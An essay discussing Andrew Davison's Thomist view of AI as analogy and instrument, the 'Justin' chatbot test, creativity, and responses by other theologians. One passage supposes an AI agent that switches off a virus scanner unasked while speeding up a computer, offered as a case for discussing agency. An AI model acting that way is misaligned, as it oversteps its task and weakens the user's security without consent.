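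Davison thinks theologians can offer philosophical resources to discussions of science, some of which did not begin with theologians. In the lecture he called Christianity a custodian of philosophical ideas, which it gathered from Aristotle and Plato among others and developed in conversation with Judaism and Islam. The history of analogy supports this. Aristotle supplied the example of "healthy", and the notion that a word can belong to one thing before another reached Latin writers chiefly through the Muslim thinkers Avicenna and Algazel. Computer scientists can use these ideas without the theology. When they ask whether a system has an ability of its own or only shows traces of human ability, they use a distinction that Suárez used to explain how creatures can be called beings.

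## Davison's later view of AI as a tool, and other responses

In *Tools are for the worker* (September 2024), Davison turns from the words we use for machine learning systems, the subject of his 2021 article, to the part these systems play in what we do. He applies Aquinas's account of instruments, which by definition act only because an agent moves them. A chisel can cut stone, for example, but it cannot carve a statue unless a sculptor uses it. Davison therefore puts the people who make and use AI in the primary position. He adds that the Thomist tradition doesn't dismiss instruments, because they let us do things we couldn't do without them.

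### What a tool contributes

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Agir en vertu d'un autre* (2022), on Aquinas's theory of instruments, opens by asking how much of the work a stick does when someone uses it to move a stone. Calling the stick the cause of the movement credits it with more than it is capable of, but it seems wrong to say that it contributes nothing. Aquinas's solution is that an action passes through the instrument and produces an effect beyond the instrument's own capacity, as when a saw helps to make a bench. He often used this idea to explain how God can be the principal cause of what happens while creatures still have real effects. So Davison is again applying to people and machines an idea that theologians applied to God and creatures.

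Aquinas distinguishes two actions in an instrument. A saw cuts by its own action because its teeth are sharp, but it makes a bench because a carpenter guides it according to a design. Davison's use of ChatGPT to learn French can be divided in the same way, though the division is a reconstruction. He told the students in his Westminster lecture that when he meets an unfamiliar French word, he asks the chatbot about it, and it may give him a whole table of the verb. Producing the table is the program's own action, while learning French is Davison's, and the program contributes to his learning only because he is trying to learn. In the question session he said of such systems, "They don't understand but we can understand with them."

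Davison writes in his abstract that he sets out six features of instruments, but he doesn't list them there. In the lecture he said that tools extend what we can do, play a real part in what we produce and leave a trace of their own nature on it. Another part of the lecture illustrates the first point. The eruption of Vesuvius turned the scrolls of a library at Herculaneum into lumps of carbon, and most attempts to unroll them destroyed them. Now a scanner records the inside of a lump, an AI system traces the rolled layers, and scholars can read texts that nobody has read for a very long time.

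In the interview with Christ Church, Oxford, Davison said that if we could say only one thing, it should be that the sculptor carved the statue, though in a sense the chisel produced it too. This example connects the two articles. "Cuts" describes the chisel's own action, but "carves" applies first to the sculptor and to the chisel only because he is using it, which is the pattern of attribution. So before asking in what sense a machine "solves" or "creates", we might ask whether the verb describes the machine's own action or the larger action to which it contributes.

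The phrase "tools are for the worker" concerns purpose. Aquinas held that a tool's value comes from its usefulness to the person who uses it, and Davison concludes that we should develop AI to serve human ends. But it isn't always obvious who the worker is. Davison told the students that social media companies use AI to choose which posts people see, in order to capture their attention and make money from it. The worker in this case is the company, even though the person scrolling through the posts is holding the device.

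A more serious difficulty is that a trained model may have too much power of its own to count as an instrument. According to the encyclopedia article *Instrumental Causality*, an instrument lacks the permanent power to perform the function to which the principal cause directs it. A saw hanging on a wall has no power to make benches, but Davison's fruit-labelling system keeps its parameters, and seemingly its power to label fruit, when nobody is using it. One could reply that labelling is to the system what cutting is to the saw, and that a larger task, such as sorting a warehouse, still needs somebody who wants the fruit sorted. This reply preserves the definition, but a carpenter whose system also chooses the design and plans the work may contribute little beyond wanting a bench.

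Davison also said in the lecture that the field might have had a better name. Some Swiss colleagues had told him about early alternatives to "artificial intelligence", and he liked "extended intelligence", because "the intelligent thing in the room is still the human being". If the intelligence is the user's and the computer only extends its reach, we no longer have to ask in what sense a machine is intelligent. This fits someone looking up French verbs, but it is less helpful with the sentence "the program solved the problem overnight", which describes something the program did while its user was asleep. We still need analogy to explain what "solved" means there.

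### The "Justin" test and the denial of understanding

Davison (2024), in *AI-generated theology is not the real thing*, told *Church Times* readers how he had questioned "Justin", a Roman Catholic chatbot that explains and defends the faith. When it started a few weeks earlier as "Fr Justin", it suggested that one could baptise somebody with a sports drink and tried to pronounce an absolution, and it soon lost its clerical title.

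Davison assumed the chatbot had basic competence and asked it about finer points. When asked how many wills Christ has, it correctly answered two, and explained why it matters that nothing divine replaces Christ's human will. It also answered correctly that Hildegard of Bingen is a saint, though by an unusual route, and that Julian of Norwich is not. It counted the Copts as Christians, discussed their disagreement with the Council of Chalcedon well, and accurately described where Catholics and Lutherans differ over justification.

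Davison's main quibble was that the chatbot treated lying as always sinful. If a murderer with a machete comes to the door and asks whether there are any women at home while your sister is staying, Davison thinks the correct answer is "No", because the man is really asking whether he can kill her.

Davison called all this "immensely impressive", yet he began the article by stating that AI "cannot understand anything". He explained that training gives a computer a good enough representation of human thought to respond sensibly to a question in English. The answer contains "a reflection of human wisdom", or sometimes of human folly.

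Davison's position does not seem to have hardened as chatbots became better at fooling people. In 2021 he took a middle way, on which human words apply to machines in a related sense. He gave the Christ Church interview after both the newspaper article and the article on tools, and in it he repeated that we are not using "remember", "create" or "solve" in a completely different way when we apply them to computers. If he had abandoned the middle way in May 2024, he had returned to it by the autumn.

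Davison was more likely denying understanding in the proper sense and leaving room for an analogical one. Theologians do something similar when they deny that God is wise as we are wise. Davison told the students that human words about God point in the right direction but don't capture what God is. Even so, "cannot understand anything" is a flat denial, and the only hint of a related sense in the article is the talk of reflection. A reflection of wisdom might be only extrinsic attribution, with all the wisdom belonging to the people who wrote the training text. But Davison also says that we can train a computer to "internalise the structure of human thought", and a computer presumably has any structure it has internalised.

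He may also think that different words need different treatment. "Understand" is not among the three verbs he gave in the interview. If awareness is part of its meaning, it applies to an unaware machine only as a metaphor, while "solve" might still apply properly. That would remove the tension, though Davison would need a way to decide which words include awareness. He told the students that he didn't know whether anyone would ever build a conscious computer, and that he was "not averse to it being possible", so his "cannot" is best read as a claim about present kinds of system.

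### Whether AI can produce something new or act by itself

In March 2025 a student asked Davison whether religion might succumb to AI. He replied that religions value creativity, and questioned whether AI can produce anything new, since we train it on what people have already done and then ask for more of the same. "Generally speaking", he said, it "just reshuffles the cards", though he allowed that it might notice connections that people had missed, or show us what Mozart would have sounded like trying to be Beethoven.

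Mathematics offers a good test of the remark. Suppose a language model constructs a counterexample nobody had thought of, settling a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. Other software checks the proof line by line and finds no mistake.

Such an answer would not be in the model's training text, so the model could not have copied it. One could still say that the proof rearranges known ideas, but mathematicians' proofs do that too. Either "reshuffling" covers this case and doesn't separate machines from people, or the remark would be false of any model that managed such a proof. Davison could point to his qualifier "generally speaking", and he was talking mainly about the arts, on which a result in mathematics has little bearing. But he could not describe everything such a model produced as "more of the same".

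Such a proof would not settle whether the model understands it. Davison had already granted that computers can beat experts without understanding. In the same session he said that AI is usually better than a doctor at interpreting an ECG (a heartbeat recording), yet he still held that nothing in the system knows anything, so better performance alone won't change his view. It might be evidence of something like understanding if the model could identify which step the argument depends on, or adapt the construction to a related problem, as a mathematician who understood the proof usually could. That would make the analogy with her understanding closer, but it would not show that the model is aware of anything.

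"Solve" is easier to defend here than "understand". To solve a problem is to produce a correct solution, and this proof would be correct whether or not anything in the machine was ever puzzled.

Davison also claimed that computer systems don't "act of their own accord". Engineers now call programs that carry out long, multi-step tasks "agents", which is confusing here because for the scholastics the agent is whoever moves the instrument. Such a program, if asked to make a slow computer run faster, might switch off the virus scanner without being told to.

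A chisel that slips also does something the sculptor didn't intend, but a slip is a single movement, whereas this program would have selected an action that nobody had asked for and carried it out. The scholastic category of the animate instrument comes closer. It includes a servant, who moves himself as well as being moved by his master's order, and who can exceed his orders. But the scholastics put him in this category because he is alive and has a will, and choosing steps towards a goal doesn't by itself show that a program has a will. A case like this would refute Davison's claim if it means that people choose everything the system does, but not if it means only that a person must set the system going.

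Davison supports the claim with an argument about responsibility. If an AI weapon kills a civilian, he says, nobody can escape blame by saying that the computer did it, since a court will ask who used the weapon and who designed it. He is probably right about the court, but holding a person responsible doesn't prove that only the person acted. A dog that bites someone has acted, even though its owner may be held responsible.

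### More than an instrument

Christ Church describes the 2021 article as much downloaded. Jiménez-Rodríguez (2026) builds directly on it in *Artificial Intelligence as Instrument, Imago Dei or Figura Hominis*, though he misspells Davison's name as "Davidson". He asks whether AI could be an image of God, as the Bible says human beings are. Some theologians hold that it cannot, because it is a tool. Noreen Herzfeld sees it as an image of the human being, and Braden Molhoek thinks a future system with general intelligence might become an image of God through its creative work. Jiménez-Rodríguez prefers to call AI a *figura hominis*, a figure of the human, meaning something that represents another reality in certain respects and has its basis in that reality. He avoids "image" because the Christian tradition reserves it for human beings in relation to God, and above all for Christ.

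Jiménez-Rodríguez bases this view on what he says Davison calls the "analogy of causal similitude", in which agents give something of their own reality to what they make. This is the maker argument, and it has the same difficulties. He says that a machine's capacities come from the people who design and program it, choose its data and set up its learning. He does not include the people who wrote the training text.

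His account of "intelligence" is more useful. Engineers usually use the word to mean processing information to solve problems, and he thinks this leaves out much of what it means for people, including the search for wisdom. Theologians and engineers both start from the human sense of the word, but theologians raise it to its most perfect sense when they call God intelligent, while engineers reduce it when they call a machine intelligent.

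Jiménez-Rodríguez also denies that AI is a "mere instrument", because AI systems propose solutions, change their surroundings, produce unexpected results and can improve their own algorithms. He quotes Pope Francis, who called AI a tool *sui generis*, or of its own kind, because it can make choices independently of the person using it. He doesn't cite Davison's article on tools, and their views are closer than they sound. He contrasts AI with "passive instruments", but an instrument in Aquinas's sense is not simply passive, since the saw really cuts. They still disagree about whether a thing that selects its own means is an instrument at all.

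Jiménez-Rodríguez ends by adapting a formula of the Fourth Lateran Council. The council taught that any similarity between creator and creature implies a greater dissimilarity, and he says the same of human beings and AI. But the council's grounds for the formula don't apply to this comparison, because the council was comparing creatures with the God who created them, whereas a person and a computer are both finite things in the same world. They may well differ more than they resemble each other, but one has to show this for each ability, and it looks doubtful for adding up a column of figures.

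Catholic writers also disagree about calling AI a "tool". Reilly (2026), in *Yes, AI Is a Tool, but It Is So Much More*, reports that Pope Leo XIV called AI "above all else a tool" to correct exaggerated talk of machines rivalling people. As his title indicates, Reilly doesn't think the description goes far enough.

Xu (2023), in *A Theological Account of Artificial Moral Agency*, draws on the Reformed tradition to reach a position like Jiménez-Rodríguez's, without mentioning Davison. Reformed theologians distinguished an archetype, the original pattern, from an ectype, its copy. God is the archetype of human beings, and Xu argues that human beings are in turn the archetype of computers, which therefore have a partial moral agency that extends ours.

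Xu replies in part to the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who count a system as a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, changes its state independently, adapts, and can cause good or evil. Xu objects that they use these criteria univocally. A learning program may be "autonomous", but its designers chose the algorithm and the data and decided when to release it. Xu also takes up an example from Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller, in which a person and an electric eye each open a door for somebody carrying a heavy package. Both perform the same function, but only the person acts voluntarily.

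These are good reasons for treating "autonomous" as analogical. Xu's positive argument is weaker. Xu argues that God gave human beings morality in creating them, and that human beings imitate God's creating and therefore pass morality on to the computers they make. But people also make benches, and nobody thinks a bench has even partial moral agency. Andreas Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for what opens when a learning machine does something that nobody controlled well enough to be fairly blamed for. Xu hopes that the likeness between the machine and its makers will close this gap, but the likeness doesn't give the makers any more control over the machine.

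Quiceno Osorio (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of an Inverted Analogy*, doesn't mention Davison either, but he worries about the same words. He argues that "intelligence" belongs first to human beings, and to machines only derivatively. The analogy is inverted when people start from the machine, treat the brain as a calculating device and conclude that AI is a greatly improved version of it. To prevent this, he suggests replacing some of the borrowed terms, for example using "data compilation" instead of "learning".

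The warning about inversion is sound, and Aquinas's distinction between the order of naming and the order of dependence supports it. We learned what intelligence is from people, so a machine's test score cannot show that people are inferior machines. The new vocabulary is less convincing, because a telephone directory is also a compilation of data, yet it cannot label a picture that its compilers never saw. Quiceno Osorio also holds that intelligence can only be personal, requiring a body, relationships and self-awareness. If so, "artificial intelligence" is at best a metaphor. But the order in which a word applies doesn't decide who does the thing better. People first used "reading an ECG" to describe what doctors do, and on Davison's own account computers now usually do it better.
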